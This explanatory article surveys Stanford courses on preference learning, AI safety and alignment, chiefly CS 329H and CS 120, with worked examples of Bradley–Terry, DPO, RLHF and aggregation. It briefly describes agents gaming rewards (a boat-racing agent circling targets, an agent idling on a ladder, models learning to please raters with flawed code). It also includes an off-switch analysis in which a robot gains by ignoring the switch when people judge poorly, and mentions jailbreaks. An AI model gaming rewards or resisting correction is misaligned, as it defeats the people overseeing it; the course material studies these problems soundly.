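# Stanford CS 329H and AI Safety Teaching at Stanford

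## What does CS 329H teach, and how has it changed since 2023?

CS 329H, Machine Learning from Human Preferences, is a graduate computer science course at Stanford University. It teaches preference learning, which means using people's choices, rankings or ratings to estimate what they want. Students also learn to build systems that act on those estimates. The course has run in the autumn quarter, a term of about ten weeks, since at least 2023.

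Preference learning bears on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm through error, misuse or unintended goals. It also bears on AI alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making systems act as people intend or value. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer or a funny joke, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. In *Introduction*, the opening slides of the 2024 edition, Koyejo gave this as a reason to learn from human feedback, which helps when judging behaviour is easier than modelling the ideal.

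Sanmi Koyejo is an assistant professor who leads Stanford Trustworthy AI Research, a group working on AI evaluation, accountability and privacy. Koyejo's homepage also lists AI Safety among several Stanford affiliations. Koyejo is the only person named on the first slides of 2023, *Introduction* (2023), and is named with Sang Truong, a PhD student in the group, on the overview slides for *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2024). In May 2026, Stanford's course catalogue listed CS 329H among Koyejo's autumn courses, along with a course on governing AI, which suggests that Koyejo taught the 2025 edition. Truong's *Services* page lists a teaching fellowship on the course for 2023–2026. Koyejo probably taught the 2026 edition too, but neither record confirms this.

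The Autumn 2026 syllabus, Stanford University's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2026), requires a course in machine learning, probability and statistics, linear algebra and calculus, and proficiency in Python. The course draws its methods from fields that are seldom taught together, including psychometrics (the measurement of mental traits), economics and reinforcement learning.

### The five units in 2026

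The 2026 schedule has 18 sessions: an introduction, three sessions on foundations, six on learning, three on action, two on inversion, two on aggregation, and a closing summary.

The foundation unit starts from a mismatch. A choice between two options is a bare fact, A or B, while a system that is to optimise something needs a number. The standard way across is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each option has a utility, a number for how much people want it, and the chance that someone picks A over B depends only on the gap between the two utilities:

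P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB)))

If A has a utility of 1 and B has a utility of 0, the model predicts that people will pick A about 73% of the time, because exp(−1) is about 0.37 and 1 divided by 1.37 is about 0.73. Equal utilities give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so utilities of 101 and 100 also give 73%.

The Bradley–Terry formula can be derived from a random utility model, in which a person's liking for an option is its utility plus random noise, and the person chooses whichever option they like more at that moment. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like shape, the model gives exactly this formula. Economists used models of this kind long before there were chatbots to train. The course slides *Human Preference Models* give the example of Daniel McFadden, who predicted demand for the Bay Area's rapid transit system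 before it opened.

The model is simple to use because it assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever else is on offer. Ten options can be ranked in more than 3.6 million ways, but under this assumption ten utilities are enough to describe how people choose. The assumption can produce wrong predictions when two options are nearly identical. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus, and then a blue bus, identical except for its paint, joins the route. The model keeps the odds between car and red bus even, so it predicts one third for each of the three options, though the commuter would still drive about half the time. Factor models, the last topic of the unit, relax a different restriction. They describe people and options by a few hidden traits, so that tastes can differ from person to person.

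In the learning unit, students estimate the utilities from data. Maximum likelihood estimation picks the utilities that make the observed choices most probable. For example, if people chose A over B in 73 of 100 comparisons, the best estimate of the gap in utility is the logarithm of 73/27, or about 1. Bayesian estimation gives a range of plausible values, which matters when there are few data and the system needs a measure of its uncertainty. Statisticians are still extending the theory. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys results for the case where the numbers of options and comparisons both grow without limit, and includes preference alignment in machine learning among the applications.

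Human judgements cost money, so one session covers how to choose which comparison to pay for next. It uses Fisher information, which measures how much an observation reveals about an unknown quantity. For a Bradley–Terry comparison between A and B, this equals p(1 − p), where p is the chance that A wins. A toss-up yields 0.25 and a pair in which A wins 95% of the time yields less than 0.05, so it is better to ask about close comparisons. A later session applies the same idea to large language models.

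Two sessions in the middle of the quarter cover the methods that brought preference learning to wide attention. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to score well on a reward learned from human judgements. Nathan Lambert, who gave a guest lecture in 2023, describes the steps in the *Introduction* to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Developers begin with a language model that can follow users' questions. They collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, usually by treating each answer's reward as its Bradley–Terry utility. They then optimise the language model for a high reward. In practice they also subtract a penalty, with a weight β, for drifting from the starting model, because the reward model only approximates what people like. Too much optimisation may produce answers that score well but that people don't like, which is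 known as reward hacking.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra. For any reward, the RLHF objective with its penalty has a known best solution: take the starting model's probability for each answer and multiply it by exp(reward/β), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Read backwards, this gives the reward in terms of the two models:

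reward = β × log(new probability / starting probability) + a term that depends only on the question

Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, so the last term cancels. This leaves a formula for the chance that people prefer one answer to the other, written entirely in terms of the language model's own probabilities. Training then adjusts the model to make the recorded preferences likely. For example, if β is 0.5 and the new model has doubled the probability of one answer and halved that of another, the formula gives a two-in-three chance that a person prefers the first answer. With DPO, developers don't need a second model or reinforcement learning, but they still rely on all the Bradley–Terry assumptions.

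The action unit covers systems that must make decisions while they are still learning, such as a recommender that sees only what its users click on. In the earlier units, the data are collected before any decision is made. In an assistance game, a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows, so the machine has reason to observe the person and ask questions before it acts. Thompson sampling balances trying things out against using what the system already knows. The system draws one plausible set of utilities from its current beliefs, acts as though they were true, and updates its beliefs based on the response. Dueling bandits apply when the only feedback is which of two options was preferred.

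The inversion unit also covers how choices can mislead. Koyejo noted in 2024 that people who rate chatbot answers tend to favour long ones and an authoritative tone. A model trained on these ratings without correction learns to be long-winded. Style control adds length and formatting to the choice model as separate causes, so the estimated utility reflects what remains after accounting for them. The session on bounded rationality goes further and treats the chooser as someone with limited time and attention, whose choices may not be the best even by their own standards.

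### Aggregation and Arrow's theorem

Everything above could be about a single person. Preference aggregation means combining the differing preferences of many people into one decision or objective, and a simple case shows why it is hard. Take three groups of equal size, with these rankings:

- Group 1: A > B > C
- Group 2: B > C > A
- Group 3: C > A > B

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so each preference has a two-thirds majority. Each group's preferences are consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so whichever option a system picks, two thirds of the people would prefer a particular other one. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled comparisons would give all three options the same utility and predict 50% for every pair, as if people were indifferent, although they all have firm views and the true figure is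 67%.

Kenneth Arrow's theorem shows that, with three or more options, no voting rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking and also meet three modest conditions: if everyone prefers A to B, so does the group; the group's order of A and B depends only on how individuals order those two; and no single person dictates the result. Majority voting can produce a circle instead of a ranking. The Borda count, which gives each option points for its place in every ranking, always yields an order (or a tie) but breaks the second condition. In a classroom example from *social choice*, a set of online teaching notes, B leads A by 50 points to 47 until 16 students move A above C. That puts A ahead of B, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, taught in the same session, shows that when there are three or more possible winners,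 a voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences under any rule except dictatorship.

Researchers are now asking these questions about language models. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) argues that learning a reward function is itself a problem of preference aggregation, and *Social Choice for AI Alignment* (2024) argues for using voting theory when human feedback diverges. A developer who pools everyone's comparisons has already chosen a voting rule, perhaps without noticing. For DPO, that rule is close to the Borda count, a connection that students derive in the course textbook's chapter *Aggregation*.

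If three people rank A > B > C and two rank B > C > A, then A beats each rival by three votes to two. But B wins seven of the pairwise comparisons and A wins six, because everyone ranks B above C. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on an even sample of those comparisons will therefore score B above A, against the majority. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe failures of this kind in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. They note that RLHF violates almost all the basic axioms of social choice, including the requirement that an option that beats every other by majority should win. They treat this as a puzzle, because RLHF works well in practice. It is also debatable whether B is the wrong answer, since nobody ranks it last and two of the five people rank A last.

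### The editions since 2023

The 2023 edition was closer to a research seminar. Students presented in seven sessions and, according to the schedule Stanford University published for that year, wrote up the sessions as course notes. The notes went through something like peer review, with a draft, feedback and a rebuttal. The paper that introduced DPO, then only months old, was additional reading in the second week. The course did not cover RLHF for language models until the end of November, when Lambert came to speak. One student session covered alignment and "expert and non-expert stakeholders".

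In 2024 the course became more conventional. The schedule lists four homework assignments and a final project, and student-led discussion shrank to two sessions. The material fell into three themes: preference models; preference measurement and optimization; and "Value, Alignment, & Human-centered Design". The last theme had one lecture on human-centred design and four by guests, including Colin Megill of Polis, a tool for finding agreement in large groups. No session title mentioned RLHF or DPO in 2024, but by 2026 each had its own session.

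Little is documented about the 2025 edition, so the 2026 changes may have begun then. Stanford's 2026 syllabus no longer includes homework. It assigns 50% of the grade to a project, 30% to three 15-minute closed-book written quizzes, and 20% to two 12-minute oral exams. Students start the project with a pre-analysis plan, which sets out the question, literature and methods before they run any experiments. They finish with a paper of up to eight pages and code that someone else can run.

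Students also have eight weekly 15-minute AI interviews. These earn no marks, but a student who misses three loses half a grade, and one who misses five loses a full grade. Attendance is treated similarly from mid-October, and a student with ten unexcused absences fails the course. Students may use any generative AI tool for the project if they disclose how they used it and take responsibility for the result. The staff may use generative AI for feedback but not for grading. Half the grade now depends on what students can write or say on the spot. This looks like a response to chatbots that can do homework, though the syllabus doesn't give that reason, and a wish to test understanding directly would lead to much the same design.

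### The textbook

The notes from 2023 and 2024 grew into a book, *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), by Truong, Koyejo and Andreas Haupt. Haupt, an economist and computer scientist, was a postdoctoral fellow in Koyejo's group and a guest lecturer in the 2026 course. The book is free to read online, with slides and four problem sets. It has one chapter on foundations, three on learning, elicitation and decisions, two on society, and a conclusion. Truong, Koyejo and Haupt want instructors to treat the warnings about each model's assumptions as core material, as important as the methods.

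They also show connections that separate courses would miss. For instance, the Elo rating system from chess fits the Bradley–Terry model one game at a time, adjusting the ratings after each result in proportion to how surprising it was.

The chapter on whose preferences count is the most directly relevant to alignment. Its thesis, stated in the accompanying slides, is that every technical choice in preference learning is also a choice about fairness. Developers who collect only the most informative comparisons may ask minority groups too few questions. Heavy users can dominate the model that DPO starts from, unless developers correct for unequal participation. These effects come from ordinary engineering decisions, so a team could easily introduce them without discussing them.

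The book and the course have since diverged somewhat. The book suggests spending about two weeks of a quarter on aggregation and fairness together, which would be four sessions. In 2026 the course spent two sessions on those topics and two more on the inversion unit, which has no chapter of its own in the book.

### Alignment and safety in the course's aims

The 2026 syllabus does not contain the words "alignment" or "safety". Its stated goal is to "build, analyse and optimize systems that are used by humans", with personalization, finetuning and assistance as the applications. In 2024, the course description included capturing "human and societal preferences and values" in AI systems, and Koyejo's opening slides listed AI alignment among the applications.

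RLHF, DPO and assistance games are alignment methods whatever heading they appear under, and they take up more of the 2026 schedule than before. At the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Scott Niekum teaches a course on learning from human demonstrations, preferences and feedback under the title *AI Alignment* (2026). He also co-wrote a paper that CS 329H students read for the alignment session in 2023. At least part of the difference between the two courses is in how they are labelled.

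But the label does fit what the Stanford course leaves out. Preference learning assumes that people can tell which of two outputs is better. In the textbook's *Conclusion*, Truong, Haupt and Koyejo discuss what happens when people cannot, for example when a model writes code with flaws that a non-expert would miss. They list scalable oversight, the search for methods of supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check, as an open problem. The 2026 schedule has no session on it, whereas CS 120, Stanford's introductory course on AI safety, had one in 2024. Truong, Haupt and Koyejo also write that learning from preferences does not automatically solve the alignment problem. Designers must still decide whose preferences to learn from, how to combine them, and when to override them.

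The 2026 course comes closest to covering safety in its project rules. Each project must include a 150-word impact statement on how others might misuse its methods, data or findings, and what would reduce that risk. Students who omit this statement, or either of the other two required disclosures, lose 10% of the course grade.

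## How does CS 120, Introduction to AI Safety, differ from CS 329H?

CS 120, Introduction to AI Safety, surveys how AI systems go wrong and the methods for making them safer. CS 329H is entirely about learning from human preferences, which takes up two lectures in CS 120. Most of the other CS 120 lectures cover topics that have no session in CS 329H, such as attacks on models, interpretability and scalable oversight.

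### From STS 10 to CS 120

Max Lamparth created CS 120, which seems to have begun as STS 10, a three-unit spring class. *Courses*, an undated list from the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a faculty-led programme on threats to humanity's survival, describes STS 10 as having lectures, readings, weekly quizzes and group discussions. Students did not need to know machine learning, though it helped. STS 10 most likely ran in spring 2024, because Lamparth finished his doctorate in August 2023 and CS 120 was running by autumn 2024. As CS 120, the course relies mainly on technical research papers and ends with a project.

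Lamparth studied physics at Heidelberg and earned his doctorate at the Technical University of Munich. He then held a postdoctoral fellowship at Stanford, where professors Clark Barrett, Steve Luby and Paul Edwards advised his research and teaching, according to Stanford University's *Max Lamparth*. Stanford University's *Our People* lists Edwards as director of the Program on Science, Technology & Society, which probably explains the STS in the first course number. Lamparth is now a research fellow in the Technology Policy Accelerator at the Hoover Institution, a public policy institute at Stanford, and is also affiliated with the Stanford Center for AI Safety.

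### What the 2025 edition covered

The autumn 2025 schedule (Stanford University, 2025) has 18 lectures over nine weeks, followed by two optional sessions for project work. Guests gave six of the lectures, five of which included speakers from outside Stanford.

The course opens with the disputed question of what "safe AI" means. Someone working through the materials independently described the first week's reading in *your ai safety focus is downstream of your agi timeline*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The reading is a 2021 paper in which Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz argue that AI safety is a social and political matter as well as a technical one, using examples like self-driving cars and content recommendation. The post's author objects that they ignore far more capable AI. If such systems arrive soon, developers must get alignment right at the start, and there is little time for gradual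 consultation with the people affected. According to the post, Lamparth thinks the same research can deal with both near-term and long-term problems. Some of the course's topics fit that view well. For example, a method for seeing why a model rejected a job applicant might also help show whether a more capable model is hiding something.

Two lectures in the second week covered reward functions, which give a system its goal, and human preferences, from which developers can learn a goal they can't write down. The next lecture was on data, since a model picks up the gaps and biases in its training examples. Martin Castillo-Quintana of the University of Chicago then taught social choice theory for engineers, the field that includes Arrow's theorem and the other voting results in CS 329H's aggregation unit.

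Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. Lamparth taught it alongside adversarial vulnerabilities, where a small change to an input causes a large mistake, and the problems that arise when several AI systems interact. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic later lectured on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse.

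Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model that produce its output. Formal methods prove mathematically that a system meets a specification for every input in a given range, whereas testing checks only the inputs someone thought to try. Both topics shared a session with safe human–AI interaction, which deals with problems such as people trusting a system too much.

Evaluation measures what a model can do and how often it fails. Governance covers the rules and institutions that determine who may build or use AI systems, and on what terms. The two also shared a session, but evaluation came up again in guest lectures. Sydney Katz of Stanford spoke on validation, or checking that a system meets its requirements before anyone depends on it. Daniel Johnson of Transluce, a non-profit research lab that builds tools for understanding AI systems, spoke on turning the study of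 model behaviour into a science.

Declan Grabb and Andrea Vallone of OpenAI gave a lecture on AI and mental health, and Deb Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, gave the last guest lecture. Lamparth also recorded an optional lecture on what intelligence is and whether it involves wanting anything.

The course changed somewhat between 2024 and 2025. The 2024 schedule (Stanford University, 2024) has two lectures on interpretability, one for researchers with full access to a model and one for those who see only its inputs and outputs. It also has a lecture on the problems with anthropomorphism, or treating AI as if it were human. The 2025 schedule has one lecture on interpretability and none on anthropomorphism, and it adds social choice, mental health and formal methods.

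### Preferences in two lectures or a whole quarter

The LessWrong reader's notes on the second week, *starting thoughts on rlhf*, give an idea of how far CS 120 goes into preference learning. The readings included a DeepMind blog post, an OpenAI paper and an overview of RLHF. Training needs hundreds of thousands or millions of rounds of feedback, more than people can supply, so the reward model provides the feedback in their place. The reader had assumed that developers used each human rating directly to adjust the language model.

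The notes then describe what could go wrong. People already miss errors when they rate summaries, and a reward model may learn what people will approve of instead of what they value. A language model trained on that reward would learn to please people. These are one reader's notes, not a record of the lectures, but they cover the mechanism and its weak points without the statistics.

CS 329H spends seven sessions on choice models and estimation before it reaches RLHF in the eighth. The difference shows in how a student could handle a known bias, such as raters' liking for long answers. After CS 120, a student could explain why the bias matters. After CS 329H, a student could apply style control, here by adding a term for length to the Bradley–Terry formula:

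P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB + γ(LA − LB))))

Here LA and LB are the lengths of the two answers, and γ is how strongly length influences the rater. Suppose people pick the longer answer, A, 73% of the time, so the total gap is about 1. If length accounts for 0.6 of this, 0.4 is left for everything else, and people would pick A about 60% of the time if the answers were equally long. To separate the two effects, the data must include pairs in which the longer answer is not also the better one. Choosing which comparisons to collect is another CS 329H topic.

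CS 120 covers preference learning only briefly because the course is broad; Lamparth himself researches the subject. In February 2026 he gave a talk at Stanford, announced by Bay Area Science (2026), on how developers turn human preferences into reward models. The talk included evidence of systematic biases in those models and ways to reduce them.

On 8 October 2024, Sang Truong, who worked on CS 329H with Koyejo, gave a guest lecture in CS 120 called "Efficient Alignment and Evaluation for the Language Models". It came just after CS 120's two introductory lectures on preferences, a subject Truong was teaching in depth. Judging by its title, the lecture may have overlapped with active learning, which means choosing which questions are worth asking people and was scheduled in CS 329H for the following Monday. Truong was not on the CS 120 schedule in 2025.

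### Scalable oversight

CS 120 also covers scalable oversight, which is meant for tasks where people cannot reliably judge the output and preference learning alone is not enough. Scalable oversight was the subject of the final lecture in 2024 and of Lamparth's last lecture in 2025.

The Bradley–Terry model shows why the problem is hard. Suppose a language model writes two programs. One is sound, and the other looks neater but has a security flaw that most reviewers miss, so 80% of them prefer it. The estimated utility gap is the logarithm of 80/20, or about 1.4, in favour of the flawed program. The standard error falls from about 0.25 with 100 comparisons to 0.025 with 10,000, but the estimate still measures how the programs look to reviewers. A reward model fitted to these choices would train the language model to write neat programs with hidden flaws.

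Lamparth sees the same difficulty in present uses of AI. He told the Hoover Institution in an interview that AI creates the most value where people can check the answer, as in code and mathematics. Elsewhere, developers have to rely on human judgement of what counts as a good answer, which is hard to define and easy to game. His examples of high-stakes settings where answers are hard to verify include mental health support and military decisions.

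Researchers have proposed several ways around the problem. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), the curriculum of a reading group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, includes two of them, debate and weak-to-strong generalization. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them. Researchers hope that checking a criticism is easier than finding it. A reviewer who would have missed the security flaw may recognise it once the opposing system points to the line. The method fails if a system can win with an argument that is persuasive but wrong, or too long for the judge to follow.

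Weak-to-strong generalization instead trains a capable model on a weaker supervisor's imperfect labels and tests whether the model outperforms the supervisor. In experiments, a small model usually stands in for the human supervisor. Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time, and the large model would be right 90% of the time if trained on correct labels. If the large model reaches 75% when trained on the small model's labels, it has recovered half of the gap. This can happen because the large model already has much of the ability the task requires, and the labels mainly indicate what it should do. But the large model may also learn to copy the supervisor's mistakes, especially systematic ones like the reviewers' preference for neat code. A small model also may not make the same kinds of mistakes as a person.

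### Preparation, work and grading

The most recent published editions compare as follows.

| | CS 120, autumn 2025 | CS 329H, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Optional machine learning recap in the first week | Machine learning, probability and statistics, linear algebra, calculus, Python |
| Reading | Research papers and some news articles | A textbook written for the course, plus papers for the project |
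| Weekly work | A quiz, with seven days to submit it | A 15-minute AI interview, with four days to do it |
| Project | A third of the grade | Half of the grade |
| Other graded work | Weekly quizzes; two peer reviews, worth a twelfth | Three closed-book quizzes (30%) and two oral exams (20%) |

CS 120 is much easier to enter than CS 329H. Its page includes advice for students who have never read an AI research paper. To accommodate different backgrounds, the project can be a set of experiments, a literature review or a policy recommendation. One of the later quizzes helps students find a topic, and the quizzes get shorter as the project deadline approaches. Students must look for related work beyond the reading list, but they are not expected to match published research.

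Stanford University's *CS329H Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2026) requires project code to reproduce every figure and table in the paper. A policy paper on whose preferences a chatbot should follow would suit CS 120, but for CS 329H the student would need to add a model and data, for example by measuring how far a pooled reward differs from each group's views.

The two courses also grade students differently. In CS 120, the project and peer reviews make up five twelfths of the grade, and most of the rest presumably comes from weekly quizzes on the lectures and required readings. This favours steady reading across many topics. The peer reviews also give students practice in judging other people's research. CS 329H no longer grades this skill, although its 2023 students reviewed one another's course notes.

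Suppose a company is building a chatbot to support people in distress. A student from CS 329H could design the comparisons to collect from users or clinicians, fit a reward model, and report how uncertain the model is and whose views it leaves out. A student from CS 120 could examine the whole plan, asking whether raters can tell good advice from advice that only sounds kind, how users might bypass the safeguards, what evidence the company needs before launch, and who is responsible for harm. Neither course alone would prepare a student to do all of this well.

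### Taking both courses

Students could fit both courses into one quarter. In autumn 2024, CS 120 met on Tuesdays and Thursdays and CS 329H on Mondays and Wednesdays. The preliminary autumn 2025 timetable in Stanford University's *Course Schedule* kept those days, put both courses at 3:00 to 4:20 p.m., and listed Koyejo as the instructor for CS 329H. A student without the background for CS 329H could take CS 120 first, but CS 120 would not teach the necessary statistics.

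It is unclear whether CS 120 ran in autumn 2026. On 25 November, nine weeks into the quarter, its page still showed the 2025 schedule. Students in 2025 relied on that page for readings, slides and deadlines, so the lack of an update suggests that the course did not run, though the staff may have moved the materials elsewhere. The Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Executive Overview* lists CS 120 as an autumn course under Lamparth, but as a foundational course and not under "Current & Upcoming". The overview may not describe any single year, because it lists Koyejo as teaching CS 221 in spring, while Stanford University's *Course Schedule* for spring 2026 names a different instructor. CS 120 does not appear in that schedule or in the one for winter 2026–27.

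## Which other Stanford courses cover alignment, language models and trustworthy AI?

Most of Stanford's other courses in this area start from a different question than CS 329H or CS 120. MS&E 338 covers controlling a future AI much smarter than its operator, and CS 329X covers fitting language models to the people who use them. Others cover how to keep a system within fixed limits, what a machine ought to do, and who should make the rules. The table lists the latest edition of each main course that has a syllabus or a timetable entry.

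| Course | Latest documented edition | Instructors | Level and preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS&E 338, Aligning Superintelligence | Undated, probably after May 2023 | Probably Benjamin Van Roy | Graduate machine learning and a course on agents |
| CS 329X, Human Centered LLMs | Autumn 2025 | Diyi Yang | Graduate |
| MS&E 318, Constrained and Safe AI | Winter 2026 | Madeleine Udell | PhD seminar; graduate optimization |
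| CS 238V, Validation of Safety Critical Systems | Winter 2027 (scheduled) | Sydney Katz | Graduate |
| CS 329T, Trustworthy Machine Learning | Autumn 2025 (preliminary timetable) | John Mitchell | Graduate; machine learning and deep learning |
| CS 186/PHIL 86, How to Make a Moral Agent | Spring 2026 | Jared Moore, David Gottlieb | Undergraduate |
| CS 134/STS 14, Introduction to AI Governance | Winter 2025 | Anka Reuel, Max Lamparth, Sanmi Koyejo, Paul Edwards | Undergraduate; all backgrounds |
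| CS 283, Governing Artificial Intelligence | Autumn 2025 | Nate Persily, Rob Reich, Anka Reuel, Sanmi Koyejo | Mixed, including law students; no prerequisites |

### Aligning a superintelligence

The course description for Stanford's *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence* defines a superintelligence as an AI much smarter than humans in practically every area of activity, and calls it plausible that people will build one within a couple of decades or less. The course emphasises stating ideas formally. Students write opinion, review or research papers, and alignment researchers give guest lectures.

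The description gives no date or instructor. The course probably ran after May 2023, because the description mentions people who rank AI risk as a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war, which echoes a public statement from that month. The most likely instructor is Benjamin Van Roy, a professor of management science and engineering. According to Stanford's page *Benjamin Van Roy*, he works on reinforcement learning and alignment and founded DeepMind's first research team in the United States. In autumn 2025, he taught several of the same topics in a course on Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of an agent acting step by step.

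MS&E 338 has a separate set of notes on reward hacking. One of the readings, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, formally defines a stand-in reward as "unhackable" if raising an agent's expected score on it can never lower the expected score on the true reward. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives an example in which a small error leads to the worst possible behaviour.

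An agent spends most of its time in an ordinary state. Each attempt to leave has a one in a hundred chance of reaching an intermediate state, which gives a reward of −1. From there the agent can reach a goal worth 100, after which it returns to the ordinary state. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. If the designer raises the intermediate state's reward from −1 to 5 because it leads to the goal, an agent that keeps completing rounds earns 105 per round, or about 1.03 per step, but one that stays in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. Training therefore favours staying there, where the true reward is −1 per step.

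The designer has mistaken a means for an end, and learning the reward from people's choices can produce the same mistake. Van Roy describes a 2017 experiment in which people compared short clips of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The trained agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. The usual method applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the total reward inside each clip, so if raters prefer to see progress towards the key, the model can fit their choices only by assigning reward to the ladder. Henrik Marklund and Van Roy proposed adding the value of the position where the clip ends, meaning the reward the agent can still expect from there. The ladder can then have value because it leads to the key, without being rewarded as the goal.

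MS&E 338 also covers reward uncertainty, which gives an agent a reason to accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), another of the readings, models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person knows which case holds and blocks only the bad plan, waiting has an expected value of 6. The robot does best by letting the person decide, because it learns from the decision what the person wants.

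This result depends on how unsure the robot is about its plan and how well the person judges it. A robot that is certain its plan is good gains nothing by waiting. If the person makes the wrong call 40% of the time, whether the plan is good or bad, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 10 = 2, the same as acting at once. If the person is wrong more often than that, the robot does better by ignoring the switch. People could well be wrong that often if they cannot follow what a much smarter system is doing.

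The course frames alignment around an operator's intent. It expressly excludes misuse, biased products, misinformation, the moral status of AI and how to organise society after superintelligence. It also excludes the aggregation of conflicting preferences, which is the last unit of CS 329H. Majority cycles can't arise with a single operator, which makes the mathematics easier. But a superintelligence that did exactly what its operator intended could still act against everyone else's wishes.

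### Language models and the people who use them

CS 329X gives weight to many people's views from the start. Yang's *Intro to Human Centered LLMs* describes it as combining natural language processing and human–computer interaction. The autumn 2025 timetable lists the course under a slightly different title, Human Centered NLP.

The third lecture of the quarter covers human preferences. In *Learning from Human Preferences*, Yang sets an assignment in which students label their own preferences and then adapt a language model to them. They produce the kind of data that CS 329H teaches students to model, and find out how hard it is to label consistently.

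Adapting a model to one person avoids the problem of combining preferences, but leaves much less data. If a student compares 50 pairs of a short and a long answer and picks the long one 25 times, the estimated utility gap is 0, with a standard error of about 0.28. The student's true chance of picking a long answer could plausibly be from 37% to 63%. Pooling a thousand people's labels would shrink the standard error to less than 0.01, but the estimate would average over people who want different things.

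In 2024, Yang's *The Ultimate Crash into LLMs & RLHF + DPO* covered language models and both training methods in one session. Other courses also teach the methods briefly. CS 221, Stanford's general course on AI, had an ethics lecture on alignment in spring 2024. In that lecture, Deng and Rivera's *Aligning Reinforcement Learning Systems with Human Intent* compared RLHF with constrained reinforcement learning. It used the well-known case of a boat-racing agent that researchers wanted to win but trained to score points. The agent learned to circle and hit the same targets instead of finishing the race. Students in CS 283, who need no technical background, read a six-page explanation of DPO and a paper comparing human feedback with feedback from an AI.

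CS 336, Language Modeling from Scratch, covers building language models. Stanford listed Hashimoto and Liang as its instructors for spring 2026. Yang and Hashimoto are due to teach CS 224N, Natural Language Processing with Deep Learning, in winter 2027.

### Limits, tests and trust

Constrained reinforcement learning, the other method in the CS 221 lecture, is a main topic of *MS&E 318* (Udell, 2026). The course surveys ways to enforce hard constraints, which are limits that a system may not violate to gain more reward. RLHF's penalty for drifting from the starting model is softer, because a high enough reward can outweigh it.

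Suppose a delivery robot's benefit from travelling at speed s is 10s − s², which is greatest at a speed of 5, but the safe limit is 3. A penalty of 2 per unit of speed lowers the best speed only to 4. A Lagrangian method, one of the classical techniques in the course, adjusts the penalty until the limit holds, here at 4 per unit. A projection network instead moves the model's output to the nearest permitted value, so 5 becomes 3. The course also covers reachability, which means working out every state a system could reach from its current one.

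These methods need a limit that somebody can write down, such as a maximum speed, and "don't be condescending" is hard to state that way. A developer could learn a measure of condescension from human judgements and constrain that, but the guarantee would apply only to the measure, including its errors. Udell's topics include alignment strategies for language models, such as fine-tuning, model editing and tool use. The seminar has a short lecture on each topic, followed by a student-led discussion of recent papers, and a research project makes up most of the grade.

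CS 238V, Validation of Safety Critical Systems, spends a quarter on the topic of Sydney Katz's guest lecture in CS 120. Katz is due to teach the course in winter 2027. Rare failures make validation difficult. If a system fails once in a million runs, a thousand tests will miss the fault 99.9% of the time. With random testing alone, an engineer would need about three million runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million.

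CS 329T, Trustworthy Machine Learning, focuses more on everyday applications of language models. It ran in spring 2021 and 2022 and in autumn 2023 and 2024. John Mitchell taught the 2024 edition with Anupam Datta of the data company Snowflake and Ankur Taly of Google. Stanford's preliminary timetable for autumn 2025 listed Mitchell as the only instructor. That is the latest listing found, so it is unclear whether the course is still running.

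In 2024, students spent most of the quarter on a project worth 70% of the grade. Stanford University's course page lists topics such as privacy, fairness, toxicity and adversarial attacks, as well as groundedness and calibration, which best show how the approach differs from preference learning. An answer is grounded if the documents that the system consulted support it. Someone comparing two answers might prefer a fluent but unsupported one, which a groundedness check would catch. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Stanford's *Schedule & syllabus* also includes a session on explainability and the quality of preference data for RLHF.

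### What a machine ought to do

The technical courses mostly assume that following people's wishes is the right aim. In *How to make a moral agent*, Moore and Gottlieb (2026) ask instead whether an AI can make ethically correct decisions or bear responsibility for them. Much of the reading predates computers. David Hume held that reason deals only with what is true or false, so it cannot move anyone to act, and moral judgements are therefore emotional reactions. Christine Korsgaard argues that anyone who values anything must value their own humanity, and therefore other people's.

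This dispute affects what preference data can show. If Hume is right, people's reactions are the natural evidence about morality. But if Korsgaard is right that some duties hold whatever anyone prefers, a reward model could fit every recorded choice and still miss those duties.

In mid-May the class looked at attempts to measure machine morality, including Delphi, a system trained to label actions as acceptable or unacceptable, and the Moral Machine, a large survey on whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. An optional reading returns to the aggregation problem, arguing against letting cars make ethical decisions based on an average vote.

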